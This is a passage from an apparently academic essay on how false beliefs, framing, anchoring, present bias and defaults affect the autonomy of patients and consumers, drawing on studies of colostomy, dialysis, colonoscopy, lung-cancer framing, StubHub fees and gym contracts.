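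The exercise corrects only excessive pessimism, though, and some patients are too optimistic. In *After Adversity Strikes*, Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2011) surveyed people who had recently lost a limb. About six weeks after surgery, the 37 patients in the analysis had an average well-being score of 56.2. They expected it to reach 63.4 three months later, but it was 56.1. In a second study, patients with a new colostomy, an operation that diverts waste through an opening in the abdomen into a bag, expected their well-being to rise by about ten points in the first month, but it rose by about four. A doctor who encouraged everyone to expect more adaptation would help people who have never had such a condition, because they tend to be too pessimistic about it, but would mislead new patients like these.

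Adaptation can also depend on what people expect. In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 71 patients who had just had a colostomy or a similar operation, which was potentially reversible for 41 of them and permanent for 30. Six months after they left hospital, average life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7 had risen from 4.06 to 4.52 in the permanent group and fallen from 4.44 to 3.95 in the reversible group, but the fall was not statistically significant. The reversible group may have ended up less satisfied because they had less reason to come to terms with their condition. Only 45 patients returned the final survey, and the researchers could not assign the operations at random, although anatomy mostly determines which one a patient receives.

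#### How far people adapt

Hiller (2023) reviewed the research in *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing* and found that disabled people in wealthy countries typically live good lives, but that their average well-being is significantly lower than other people's and stays lower. These findings count against the stronger conclusion, drawn by some writers, that people get used to almost anything. Hiller also corrects a common account of a famous 1978 study of accident victims. The 29 people with spinal cord injuries rated their happiness before the accident at 4.41 out of 5 and about a year after it at 2.96, a large drop, though smaller than the researchers had expected.

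Not all dialysis patients adapt, either. *Expectations and Experiences of Patients Recently Initiated to Centre-Based Dialysis Treatment* cites a Canadian study in which 61 per cent of patients regretted starting dialysis, and a US study in which 7 per cent did. *Real experience of young and middle-aged hemodialysis patients*, a synthesis of 22 interview-based and similar studies, describes frequent distress and despair about the future. These findings are compatible with good average moods, because someone can enjoy most of the day and still regret what the treatment has done to their marriage or career. *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy* (Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues, 2005) reports that the usual gap between patients and the public is reversed for pain, with people in pain rating the condition as worse than other people do.

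Part of the impact bias also comes from how researchers measure feelings. Levine, Lench and colleagues found in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that forecasts are more accurate when people report their feelings about the event itself, or report them right after it, than when they report how they feel in general after a delay. Someone who says losing a job will make them miserable may mean they will be miserable whenever they think about it. Riis and colleagues largely avoided this mismatch because their participants predicted and reported their general mood on the same five levels.

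Most participants in these studies were imagining a condition or already living with one, and few were deciding whether to accept it, so it is uncertain how often a bad forecast leads a patient to the wrong treatment. People with ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, often refuse to have the colon removed, although according to *Perceived and Actual Quality of Life With Ulcerative Colitis (2011)* the operation might improve their quality of life. Some may be overestimating how unhappy they would be afterwards, but others may fear the surgery or hope that their drugs will work. Riis and colleagues also note that people value meaning, achievement and identity as well as mood. A person who correctly expected to be cheerful on dialysis could still refuse it because it would end the work they care about.

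### Unreliable memories of past feelings

Patients deciding about a treatment they have had before can be misled by their memory of it. When people sum up a long experience, they give too much weight to its most intense moment and its ending, and too little to how long it lasted, which is called the peak-end effect. A patient who remembers only a few moments from an hour of changing discomfort can misjudge how bad the hour was as a whole.

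Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Daniel Kahneman (2003) tested the effect in a randomised trial of colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the bowel. For some patients, doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time before removing it, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what had come before. These patients had a longer examination with more total discomfort, yet they remembered it as less unpleasant. They were also somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy over the following years.

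It is hard to say which group decided more autonomously whether to return for another examination. Patients who had the ordinary examination remembered a more painful ending, and some may have avoided a test that they wanted on balance. Patients who had the extra minutes remembered the examination as less painful than it was. A patient who wants above all to detect cancer early is better off with the less painful memory, but only by luck, as Ruth was when the neighbour's illness happened to be a stroke.

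People who have recovered from a condition can misremember it too. For *Misremembering colostomies*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 95 current colostomy patients, 100 former patients whose colostomies had been reversed, and 567 members of the public. They used the time trade-off method, in which respondents say how much shorter a life they would accept in exchange for full health. Current patients valued life with a colostomy much more highly than the public did, but former patients valued it about as little as the public did. The researchers suspect that former patients were relying on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected their lives.

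Former colostomy patients who have returned to full health may remember the colostomy accurately but judge it against a higher standard. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, in *It must be awful for them*, found that people's ratings of a health condition depend on their own current health, and argue that this casts doubt on the objectivity of both patients and non-patients. But other studies have found memory errors more directly, by comparing what people recalled with what they had reported at the time. The colostomy patients whom Peeters and colleagues followed recalled an improvement of about nine points over the first month, more than twice what their earlier answers showed. The healthy people in the dialysis study remembered a worse week than the one they had recorded.

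Such errors make it hard to learn from experience. Meyvis and colleagues (2010), in *Misremembered Forecasts*, argue that people fail to notice their forecasting mistakes because they misremember what they predicted. A woman who expected a colostomy to ruin her life and then coped well may come to believe that she had always expected to cope, and so have no reason to distrust her next forecast.

### Fees that appear at the end

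Sellers can also mislead consumers about their options by holding back part of the price. Thomas Blake and colleagues (2021) ran a field experiment on StubHub, a ticket resale website. The site showed some customers the full price from the start and showed others a lower price, adding the fees only at checkout. Customers who saw the fees late were more likely to complete a purchase, spent more, and tended to buy more expensive seats.

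Unlike Ruth, these customers reason correctly from the prices they have seen, but those prices leave out the fee. If the fee is 20 per cent, a better seat listed at $150 seems to cost $50 more than one listed at $100, but the real difference is $60. A rival site that sells a seat like the $100 one for $110 with no fee looks more expensive, although the $100 seat will really cost $120. By checkout the buyer knows the full price of the chosen seat, but may still have a false belief about how it compares with the others.

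A false comparison may not fully explain why buyers accept the fee. A buyer who has worked out all the prices may still decide that starting the search again is not worth the trouble. Others may already think of the seat as theirs and see the fee as the price of keeping it. For them, revealing the fee late has changed what they want, so correcting their beliefs would not undo its effect.

### When a false belief defeats autonomy

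An obvious proposal is that a false belief undermines autonomy only if it is decisive, meaning that the person would have chosen differently without it. On this view, a patient who overestimates the risk of a rare complication, but would refuse surgery at any level of risk, still chooses autonomously. A woman who chooses mastectomy only because she wrongly thinks it is more likely to save her life has a decisive false belief.

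Each year the drug prevents 3 strokes in 100 patients like Ruth and causes 1 extra serious bleed. If she considers a stroke four times as bad as a bleed and weighs outcomes by their probability, the benefit is 3 × 4 = 12 and the harm is 1. If she believes the drug causes 5 extra bleeds, she overestimates the risk fivefold, but she should still take it, because 12 is more than 5. Her mistake becomes decisive only if she believes it causes more than 12.

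A tiny mistake could change the decision of another patient, who thinks a bleed is 2.9 times as bad as a stroke. On the true figures, the drug's benefit is worth 3 and its harm 2.9, so he should take it. If he believes that it causes 1.1 extra bleeds instead of 1, the harm becomes 3.19 and he should refuse. He loses almost nothing by this error, since by his own values the options were nearly equal. Whether a mistaken belief changes a decision is therefore a poor guide to how much the person loses by it, and anyone deciding how hard to press a patient to reconsider needs to know both.

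The test also gives the wrong answer when someone has several false beliefs that would each be enough to produce the same choice. Suppose Ruth overestimates the risk of bleeding and also wrongly believes that the drug causes dementia, and either belief alone would make her refuse it. Correcting only one would not change her decision, so neither belief is decisive under the test, even though she would take the drug if both were corrected. The test works better if all the relevant errors are corrected together. But the more beliefs that have to be corrected, the harder it is to be sure what she would want.

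The law can require doctors to disclose a fact even if it would not change the patient's choice. As Pugh explains, under the *Montgomery* ruling, which governs medical negligence in England and Wales, information is material if a reasonable patient in the same situation would probably consider it important, or if the doctor ought to realise that this particular patient would. This is sensible for disclosure, since a doctor cannot know in advance which fact will determine the patient's choice. But it does not follow that every false belief about a material fact makes a decision less autonomous.

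Disclosure rules also concern what the doctor provides, and a patient can receive accurate information and still hold a false belief. Ruth's doctor told her the right figures, which matters for whether the doctor acted properly and whether anyone wronged her, but it does not make her belief true or bring her decision closer to what she wants. Similarly, nobody was at fault when Pugh's Sheila drank the contaminated water, but her ignorance still defeated her purpose. If autonomy matters because it lets people direct their lives by their own values, a decisive false belief damages it whether or not someone supplied the truth.

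On the opposing view, a patient who has heard the facts and rejects them has exercised her own judgement, and calling this a failure of autonomy would let doctors disqualify anyone who disagrees with them. That danger is greatest where the evidence is unsettled or the disputed "fact" is partly a value judgement. The mastectomy belief is an easier case because it concerns survival, and trials can settle it. Even there, the objection is a reason not to overrule the patient, but a doctor may still question her reasoning. Brown and Salmon hold that clinicians can properly challenge such a belief when it is false.

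People's predictions of how they will feel are harder to challenge, because nobody can know beforehand whether they are right. Some women at risk of breast cancer choose preventive mastectomy because they believe that only the most drastic action will reassure them. This belief may well decide their choice, and it may be false, since a woman can have the operation and go on worrying. A doctor can correct her if she is wrong about how other women have felt after the operation. Their experience is evidence about how she will feel, but she may reasonably think that she is different from most of them.

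## Biases that change what people seem to prefer

People who are wrong about their options need better information or help using it. Neither does much for people who have the facts right but would choose differently if someone had worded or ordered the options another way or mentioned an irrelevant number first. A framing effect occurs when describing the same facts differently changes people's choices.

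Framing makes effective autonomy harder to judge than false beliefs do. When Ruth refuses the blood thinner because she overestimates the risk of a bleed, her wish to avoid a stroke still shows which choice would have suited her. If a patient accepts an operation but refuses it when the same facts are described differently, at most one of her answers can match a settled preference, and she may not have one.

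### The lung cancer experiment

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some participants read how many patients would survive.

| Of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation therapy |
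|---|---|---|
| Alive after treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Some participants read how many of 100 patients would survive surgery or radiation, and others read how many would die. With surgery, 10 would die during treatment, 32 by one year and 66 by five years. With radiation, the figures were 0, 23 and 78. Surgery was chosen by 75 per cent of participants who read about survival and 58 per cent of those who read about death. The wording affected all three groups of participants, including the physicians. McNeil and colleagues thought that the risk of dying during treatment put people off surgery, and that the gap between 0 and 10 deaths looks bigger than the gap between 100 and 90 survivors.

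Some participants may have misread the figures. In *Numbers do not add up!*, Macchi and Zulato (2021) repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan and found a much larger effect, with 81.3 per cent choosing surgery under the survival wording and 20.0 per cent under the death wording. Students of medicine and statistics were as susceptible as the rest. But several participants complained that the sums were wrong. They had added 10, 32 and 66 and got 108 deaths among 100 patients, not realising that the 66 included the earlier deaths. The same mistake gives 101 deaths for radiation, which makes it look safer than surgery.

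Macchi and Zulato then reworded the death figures for a new group to say that 10 patients would die during surgery, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five years. Surgery was about equally popular with people given survival figures (73.3 per cent) and people given death figures (71.1 per cent). A third study, of 430 people, used only death figures. Surgery was chosen by 17.0 per cent of those who read the original wording and 68.5 per cent of those who read the "more" wording.

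Much of the effect in Milan therefore came from a false belief about the options, which a clearer explanation could correct. It is less certain that this explains the whole 1982 result. The two nearly equal percentages come from 33 of 45 people and 32 of 45, and these groups are so small that the true difference could still be as large as the 17 points McNeil and colleagues found.

### Framing in other health decisions

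Misreading does not explain every framing effect. In a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. Most participants preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. When the certain option was described as 400 people dying, most preferred the gamble. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, part of an online catalogue of replications, lists four replication attempts, all successful, including one with more than 7,000 participants. "Saves 200" leaves the other 400 unmentioned, but some framing effect remains even when researchers describe every option in full.

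Hodges, Stoyanova and Galizzi (2023), in *End-of-Life Preferences*, tested wording that patients meet in practice. British people usually record their end-of-life wishes on a form for refusing treatment, whereas American forms offer a choice between comfort and a longer life. In a preregistered experiment, 801 British adults completed one kind of form or the other. Of those given the American-style form, 84.1 per cent chose comfort-oriented care, compared with 65.4 per cent of those given the British-style form, where choosing it meant exercising a "right to refuse treatment". The forms required no arithmetic, so miscalculation can't explain the difference, but some people may have taken "refuse" to mean that they would receive less care of every kind. The participants were also 34 years old on average, and probably few had thought much about dying.

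The evidence from patients and from real behaviour is weaker. *A systematic review of the effects of positive versus negative framing* covers 12 studies of cancer treatment and reports that people without cancer consistently show the effect. But in *How does the frame of communication affect cancer patients’ decisions?*, Yoshida, Hirai and colleagues gave 1,360 people with cancer one of six versions of a doctor's advice to stop a treatment that no longer worked. Between 15.3 and 22.5 per cent of each group wanted to continue, and no version differed significantly from the neutral one. The versions were not strictly equivalent, since one mentioned the cost to society and another the benefit to the family, so the study tests persuasion better than it tests framing. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled 35 studies with 16,342 people in 2011 and concluded that framing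 health messages positively or negatively may have little if any effect on what people do. Wording clearly alters what people say they would choose in an imagined situation, but how often it decides a real treatment is much less clear.

### Anchors and decoys

Shoppers respond to wording too. *Computational meaningfulness as the source of beneficial cognitive biases* cites the example of ground beef, which people rate as tastier and less greasy when they read that it is 75 per cent lean rather than 25 per cent fat. A number or an additional product can also affect shoppers.

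Anchoring can affect what people will pay, just as it pulled estimates of African membership of the United Nations towards the number on a wheel. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) showed business students products including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. The experimenters sold some of the products based on these answers, so an inflated figure could cost a student money. The 20% of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while the 20% with the lowest offered $16.

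Other researchers have repeatedly confirmed that anchors distort numerical estimates. The first Many Labs project, which repeated well-known experiments in 36 samples, found larger effects than the original study had. Anchors affect prices less reliably. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) repeated the procedure with ordinary goods and found very weak effects. A meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides (2021) found a moderate average effect. An arbitrary number probably shifts what people will pay, but it seldom triples the amount.

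A decoy is an option that hardly anyone should want, but that makes a similar option look better. Suppose a shop sells headphones with a 10-hour battery for $100 and a 20-hour pair for $150. If it adds an 18-hour pair for $170, nobody has a reason to buy that pair, because the $150 pair is cheaper and lasts longer. Yet more customers may now choose the $150 pair. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported this effect in 1982. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin (2014) found that it depends heavily on people comparing numbers in a table and mostly disappears when they see pictures of the products or try them. Decoys are therefore a weaker example than anchors of a bias that changes what people buy.

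### A true preference under the distortion

On one view, people have true preferences that framing and anchoring conceal. Thaler and Sunstein, for example, describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control. A student's true price for the keyboard would then be whatever she would have offered under those conditions, and a framed or anchored choice would lack effective autonomy whenever it differed from the person's true preference.

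In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), the economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden accept that this view fits some cases. Energy companies often sell the same electricity at different prices, and customers confused by complicated tariffs sometimes pay more than they need to. We can safely assume they would rather pay less. The lung cancer experiment may be similar, since people who mistakenly counted 108 deaths presumably wanted the treatment that would keep more patients alive.

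In other cases neither answer is clearly a mistake. Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave some students a coffee mug and asked how much they would sell it for. Others chose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups were deciding whether to leave with a mug or with cash, but the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Having just received a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but the experiment does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

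Infante and colleagues argue that the search for a true value assumes an "inner rational agent", a perfect reasoner whose choices are distorted by faulty psychology. To challenge this, they imagine Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but perfect attention, memory, knowledge and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much the fruit would benefit his health. But no calculation tells him how much health a given amount of pleasure is worth, so he may find neither option better overall. He still feels Joe's pull towards the more prominent one, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by giving in to it. Removing all of Joe's errors would then leave his choice just as dependent on the display.

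If a perfectly rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking, perhaps arbitrarily. Infante and colleagues argue that Joe never had this invented ranking as a hidden preference.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose account of preferences Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had criticised, questions their argument in *On the Econ within* (2016). He distinguishes three claims: that no psychology supports the idea of corrected preferences, that there is little evidence about what those preferences are, and that policy should make choosing easier instead of satisfying those preferences. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they were attacking.

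The distinctions are useful because people can have preferences that are hard to discover. Joe may firmly prefer cake to liver but have no preference between cake and fruit. The SuperReasoner example shows that removing someone's errors may not reveal a preference, but it does not show that people never have one. Whether a framed choice hides a true preference therefore has to be judged separately for each person and pair of options.

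### A preference made at the moment of choice

On the opposing view, people often construct a preference when asked to choose, out of whatever comes to mind. Query theory, one account of how they do this, holds that they silently ask themselves for reasons on each side in turn and find more reasons for the side they consider first. Framing changes which side that is. The survival wording, for instance, might lead patients to think first of reasons for surgery, while the death wording might lead them to think first of reasons against it.

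*A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) reports that making people consider the reasons in a different order reduced the framing effect on choice from 0.92 standard deviations to 0.39, with about 1,700 participants in each condition. So framing seems to work partly through the order of people's thoughts. The result does not prove that people had no preference beforehand, because someone with a preference might also lose sight of it when the reasons came to mind in an unhelpful order.

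If people construct a preference entirely on the spot, the definition of effective autonomy gives an odd result. A student who offers $56 for the keyboard because her social security number ends in 93 is willing to pay $56 at that moment. Her decision matches her desire, but only because the anchor produced both.

### Hard choices

Serious medical decisions can leave people without a preference even after they have thought carefully. Raskoff (2022), in *Nudges and hard choices*, calls a decision a hard choice if the person prefers each option in some respects but has no preference overall. Suppose Martin has advanced cancer and wants both comfort and more time with his family. More chemotherapy would give him about six months, but he would feel ill for three of them. Hospice care would give him about four comfortable months. His doctor also mentions a harsher drug, which would give him five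 months, but he would feel ill for four of them.

Martin is sure that a month of illness is worth less to him than a comfortable month, but he cannot say how much less. He puts it between 0.2 and 0.8 of a comfortable month, and no figure in that range seems more right to him than the others. If a month of illness is worth *w* comfortable months, chemotherapy is worth 3 + 3*w* comfortable months, hospice care 4, and the harsher drug 1 + 4*w*.

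| Option | Value if *w* = 0.2 | Value if *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Hospice care | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Harsher drug | 1.8 | 4.2 |

Chemotherapy beats hospice care only if *w* is more than one-third, so Martin's values do not decide between them.

Martin is not indifferent either. Philosophers test for indifference by asking whether a small improvement to one option would settle the choice, as it should if the person values the two exactly equally. Raskoff applies this test to someone torn between becoming a doctor and becoming a philosopher, who would usually still be torn if doctors' pay rose by 1 per cent. Similarly, an extra week of comfortable life would raise hospice care from 4 to about 4.25, which is still within the range for chemotherapy, so Martin would remain undecided. Flipping a coin is a sensible way to choose between equal options, but it seems a poor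 way for Martin to decide how to spend the rest of his life.

The test cannot rule out, however, that Martin has a definite *w* of 0.5 without knowing it, because an extra week would not end his doubts in that case either. In reply to a similar worry, Raskoff argues that some choices stay hard even after people have gathered all the relevant information, but knowing one's own preferences takes more than gathering information. Whether Martin has a hidden preference matters because he can choose against his preference only if he has one.

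Suppose Martin has no overall preference between chemotherapy and hospice care. Schwab's definition of effective autonomy requires Martin's decision to correspond to his autonomous desires. If that means choosing what is best by his values as a whole, neither option qualifies, and he cannot have effective autonomy however carefully he thinks. If it means only avoiding what is worse by his values, both options qualify, and he has effective autonomy even if his doctor's choice of words determined his decision.

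Raskoff answers that Martin has to settle the trade-off himself. She distinguishes decisional autonomy, which is choosing what one already prefers, from formative autonomy, which is deciding how to weigh one's values. Suppose Martin thinks about what the ill months would be like and whom he would see during them, and decides that each is worth half a comfortable month. Chemotherapy is then worth 4.5 comfortable months to him and hospice care is worth 4, so he now prefers chemotherapy, and his decision matches a preference he formed himself.

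Raskoff, borrowing a term from the philosopher Ruth Chang, says that people drift when they take the path of least resistance without making up their minds. In her example, an adviser enrols a student in pre-medical courses, gives her brochures about medical schools, and tells her she is free to cancel and pursue philosophy instead. The student may become a doctor without ever deciding that she would rather be one. She may also come to prefer the career once she is in it, which Raskoff thinks is arguably worse, because the adviser has then settled her preferences for her. Raskoff doesn't claim that drifting always leaves people worse off, or that formative autonomy always comes first. It matters little, for instance, whether a diner drifts into ordering oatmeal instead of pancakes.

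### What unsettled values still rule out

One reply is that people with unsettled values still have values, and that these limit what framing can do. Martin cannot decide between chemotherapy and hospice care, but he has good reason to reject the harsher drug, because chemotherapy is better for every *w* he accepts. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found a similar pattern. The students' prices depended on an arbitrary number, but nearly all of them valued the better wine above the ordinary one. Effective autonomy can therefore survive in a looser form, in which people choose an option that their own range of values does not rule out. By this standard, a description would damage Martin's effective autonomy if it led him to take the harsher drug, but not if it led him to choose hospice care.

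Defenders of nudges say that framing only moves people who have no strong preference against the result. Raskoff discusses a version of this argument by Moti Gorin and colleagues. It is based on a study of seriously ill patients whose choices about end-of-life care had followed the option preset on a form. When researchers told the patients about the preset option, none changed their choice. Gorin and colleagues concluded that doctors may steer patients who lack settled preferences towards what is best for them.

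Raskoff thinks this "gets things backwards". Patients without a settled preference are the easiest to steer, and they still have something important to settle. The patients' refusal to change their minds is weak evidence either way. They may have preferred that care all along, been content with either kind, or come to prefer it because they had already chosen it.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Martin's values protect him from being led by framing into something he would reject, provided that he understands the options. Many of the people in Milan did not understand theirs, and chose a treatment that probably went against their own aims. But Martin's values do not determine how he should weigh comfort against time, so they cannot keep somebody else from deciding that for him. A patient can still choose to leave such a trade-off to her doctor, because she has then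 decided who should settle it, which is different from never noticing that there was anything to settle.

Framing can also affect how people settle a trade-off. If people find more reasons for whichever side they consider first, Martin could think hard and sincerely conclude that a month of illness is worth 0.8 of a comfortable one, but only because his doctor began with the number of patients still alive after six months. He could check by going through the decision again with the number who had died. If his figure changes whenever the description does, he has not settled the trade-off yet. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both survival and death figures chose surgery more often than people who saw only death figures, so a second description can change the answer.

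## Biases that keep people from acting on their own plans

Unlike Martin, many people have the facts right, know what they want and have made a decision, but still don't carry it out. Ruth's forgotten prescription is an example. Economists have studied two tendencies behind such lapses. People give extra weight to immediate burdens and pleasures, and they tend to leave existing arrangements alone.

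### Present bias

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) describes a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. O'Donoghue and Rabin expect that in February virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but that on 1 April most people would put the work off, even though waiting adds an hour of work. This reversal is a sign of present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits.

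O'Donoghue and Rabin use a simple formula for it. If *u₀* is how good or bad today will be for a person, *u₁* the same for the next period, and so on, then the value the person now puts on a plan is

*u₀* + β(δ*u₁* + δ²*u₂* + δ³*u₃* + …)

The number δ (delta) stands for ordinary impatience and reduces an event's weight by the same proportion for every period of delay. The number β (beta) reduces the weight of everything after today. Someone with a β of 1 has no present bias and never reverses a plan merely because time has passed. If β is less than 1, the person treats two future days almost alike but cares much more about the earlier one once it arrives.

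Suppose Ruth has agreed to take the blood thinner but needs a check-up before she can start. The trip and the needles are a burden of 6 on the day, and the check-up brings a benefit of 8 later. Her β is 0.6 and her δ is 1. When she books the appointment a month ahead, both the burden and the benefit lie in the future, so the check-up is worth 0.6 × (8 − 6) = +1.2 to her. On the morning of the appointment, the burden is immediate and only the benefit is discounted, so the check-up is worth −6 + 0.6 × 8 = −1.2, and she stays at home.

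With these numbers, Ruth would book any check-up whose benefit was above 6 but attend only if it was above 10, so she would book and then skip any check-up whose benefit fell in between. Economists who have estimated β from behaviour outside the laboratory have found values between 0.5 and 0.8, so 0.6 is not extreme. O'Donoghue and Rabin concede in *Present Bias* (2015) that the model is "clearly not 'correct'", as no model is, but argue that it has improved economists' explanations of behaviour in several fields.

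The harm present bias does depends on whether people foresee it. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people sophisticated if they know they will be tempted to abandon their plans, and naive if they expect to keep to them. A sophisticated Ruth might ask the clinic to charge her for missing the appointment. She would go if losing the money felt worse than −1.2, and because she would then expect never to pay the charge, she has good reason to agree to it. A naive Ruth would see no need for the charge. People sometimes restrict themselves like this, for example by joining savings clubs that lock up their money until Christmas, but O'Donoghue and Rabin think most people underestimate how far they will stray from their plans.

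Naivety is the bigger danger for unpleasant tasks. Suppose Ruth also needs dental treatment. The discomfort counts as −6 whenever she has it, and the benefit is worth 20 if she has it now and 1 less for each month she waits. Going now is worth −6 + 0.6 × 20 = 6 to her, and going next month is worth 0.6 × (19 − 6) = 7.8, so she waits. Next month she makes the same comparison and waits again, still expecting to go the month after.

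People who expect to give in to a temptation later can be more likely to give in now. Someone trying to leave her savings untouched has less reason to hold back now if she expects to spend them next year anyway. Present bias can also lead people to buy things they soon regret, which is one reason the law gives some buyers a cooling-off period.

### Which judgement should count

Ruth's judgement when she booked the check-up conflicts with her judgement on the day. Whether skipping it shows a lack of effective autonomy depends on which judgement represents what she wants. O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that such comparisons are difficult in principle, because the model assumes that people's preferences differ from one moment to another. In most situations they favour the "long-run perspective", meaning what a fully informed person would now wish about their own future behaviour. On that view, Ruth's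 judgement when she booked was right.

The best reason for agreeing is that Ruth would be reluctant on whatever day the appointment fell. If the clinic rang that morning and offered to move it to next week, she would gladly accept, and next week she would be just as reluctant. She gives extra weight to whichever day is today, so her reluctance does not reflect a lasting view about check-ups. Dworkin's account of autonomy supports the same answer, since Ruth would probably reject the impulse to stay at home if she reflected on it.

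Putting off the dental treatment for a year leaves Ruth worse off even by her impatient judgement on the day she first delayed it, so there is no need to choose between her judgements. After a year's wait, the treatment is worth only 8. On that first day, having it a year later was worth 0.6 × (8 − 6) = 1.2 to her, while having it at once was worth 6.

The long-run view leaves room for people to change their minds when they learn more, which matters because planning is easy for someone who is not yet in pain. A patient may agree to six rounds of chemotherapy and want to stop after the third because the nausea is far worse than she imagined. Holding her to the plan would be a mistake, because her later judgement is better informed. Under O'Donoghue and Rabin's definition, what counts is what she would wish if she were fully informed, and she was not when she made the plan. Coming first does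 not give a decision special authority, but an earlier decision deserves more weight than a later one if the only thing that has changed is that the burden is closer.

A doctor can't see directly whether a patient who misses a check-up still wants it, but her later behaviour offers a clue. If she apologises and books another, she probably does. If she stops booking, she may have changed her mind.

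### Paying for a gym and not going

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier used card swipes to track the visits of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. At two of the clubs, people could pay at least $70 a month under a contract that renewed until cancelled, pay ten months' fees for a full year that then expired, or buy ten visits for $100. Those who chose the monthly contract without an employer subsidy went an average of 4.4 times a month in their first six months, so each visit cost them about $17. For the same number of visits, 80 per cent would have paid less with the ten-visit pass. Over a whole membership, they overpaid by an average of $614 out of the $1,423 they spent.

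Gym members on monthly contracts seem to have expected to go more often than they did. Gym-goers interviewed at a California shopping mall predicted 9.5 visits for the following month, while members of the New England clubs averaged 4.2. At 9.5 visits, the monthly contract would have been a bargain at about $8 a visit. The comparison is only suggestive because the two groups are different people, but 30 of 48 people at the mall preferred a pass to the monthly contract when the researchers asked them to assume five visits a month.

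Members were also slow to leave. On average, 2.3 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, which cost $187 in fees, and a fifth of members took at least four months. Cancelling required only a letter or a visit to the club. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that someone who has stopped going loses about $2.33 for each day she delays, so even if cancelling took an hour's effort, it would make sense to wait no more than four or five days for a convenient moment. Members who had paid extra for the freedom to leave at any time were 17 per cent more likely to be enrolled after a year than those who had committed for the year.

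Some of this could be deliberate. A sophisticated member might pay the extra $7 a visit for a flat-rate contract as a commitment, because she knows that she will exercise more if each visit is free. But this doesn't explain the slow cancellations. In DellaVigna and Malmendier's calculations, sophisticated members would delay for less than 15 days even with a β of 0.5, while naive members with a β of 0.7, who always mean to cancel tomorrow, would delay for about two months, as the real members did. Sales pressure could also explain much of the pattern, though not the overoptimistic forecasts.

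Gym members who paid too much because they overestimated their willpower held a false belief, as the StubHub buyers did, but theirs was about themselves. Telling them the price of the ten-visit pass would not have corrected that belief. Members of one health insurance plan received a written list of both options, and those who chose the monthly contract still paid about $10 a visit when they could have paid $6.

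### Why people stay with a default

Continuing to pay for an unused gym membership is an example of status quo bias, the tendency to stay with an existing arrangement that one would not choose if starting over. Defaults work largely through this tendency. Companies and hospitals can predict that many people will stay with a default, but not why, and whether the default has damaged someone's autonomy depends on why that person stayed.

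Some people stay with a default because changing takes effort, or because they forget. If they would prefer another option, the default has led them away from what they want, and they have not made a decision that anyone could defend as theirs. But effort can also be a good reason to stay. Someone who notices that a different electricity tariff would save her $5 a year, and decides the saving isn't worth an hour on the phone, has chosen to stay. Effort becomes a problem when present bias exaggerates it, as when somebody spends two months avoiding a letter that would save her $187.

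Other people take the default as advice. If a hospital tests everyone for HIV unless they decline, a patient may infer that experts think most people should have the test. She would be right, since the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did recommend it. People ordinarily rely on expert advice in governing their own lives. But if the inference is wrong, for example because the hospital chose the default to save money, the patient has a false belief that may determine her choice.

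A default can also serve as a reference point, the state from which people measure gains and losses. Losses tend to count for more than equal gains, so people give extra weight to whatever they would lose by leaving the default. Suppose a patient values extra time at 6 and comfort at 5, and gives losses double weight. With no default, she would choose extra time. If a form starts with comfort, switching would gain her 6 and lose her 5, which feels like 10, so she stays with comfort. If the form starts with extra time, switching would gain her 5 and lose her 6, which feels like 12, so she stays with extra time.

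On reflection, she seems to have little reason to endorse counting comfort double, since a mark on a form has not given her any comfort to lose. But by her own values the two options were nearly equal, so she loses little by keeping the default. Another patient, who valued extra time at 12, would leave the comfort default, because a gain of 12 outweighs a loss that feels like 10. Defaults that work this way therefore mostly affect people with weak preferences. Patients like Martin, who have no overall preference, lose something different, which is the chance to make the trade-off themselves.

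### Forgotten subscriptions

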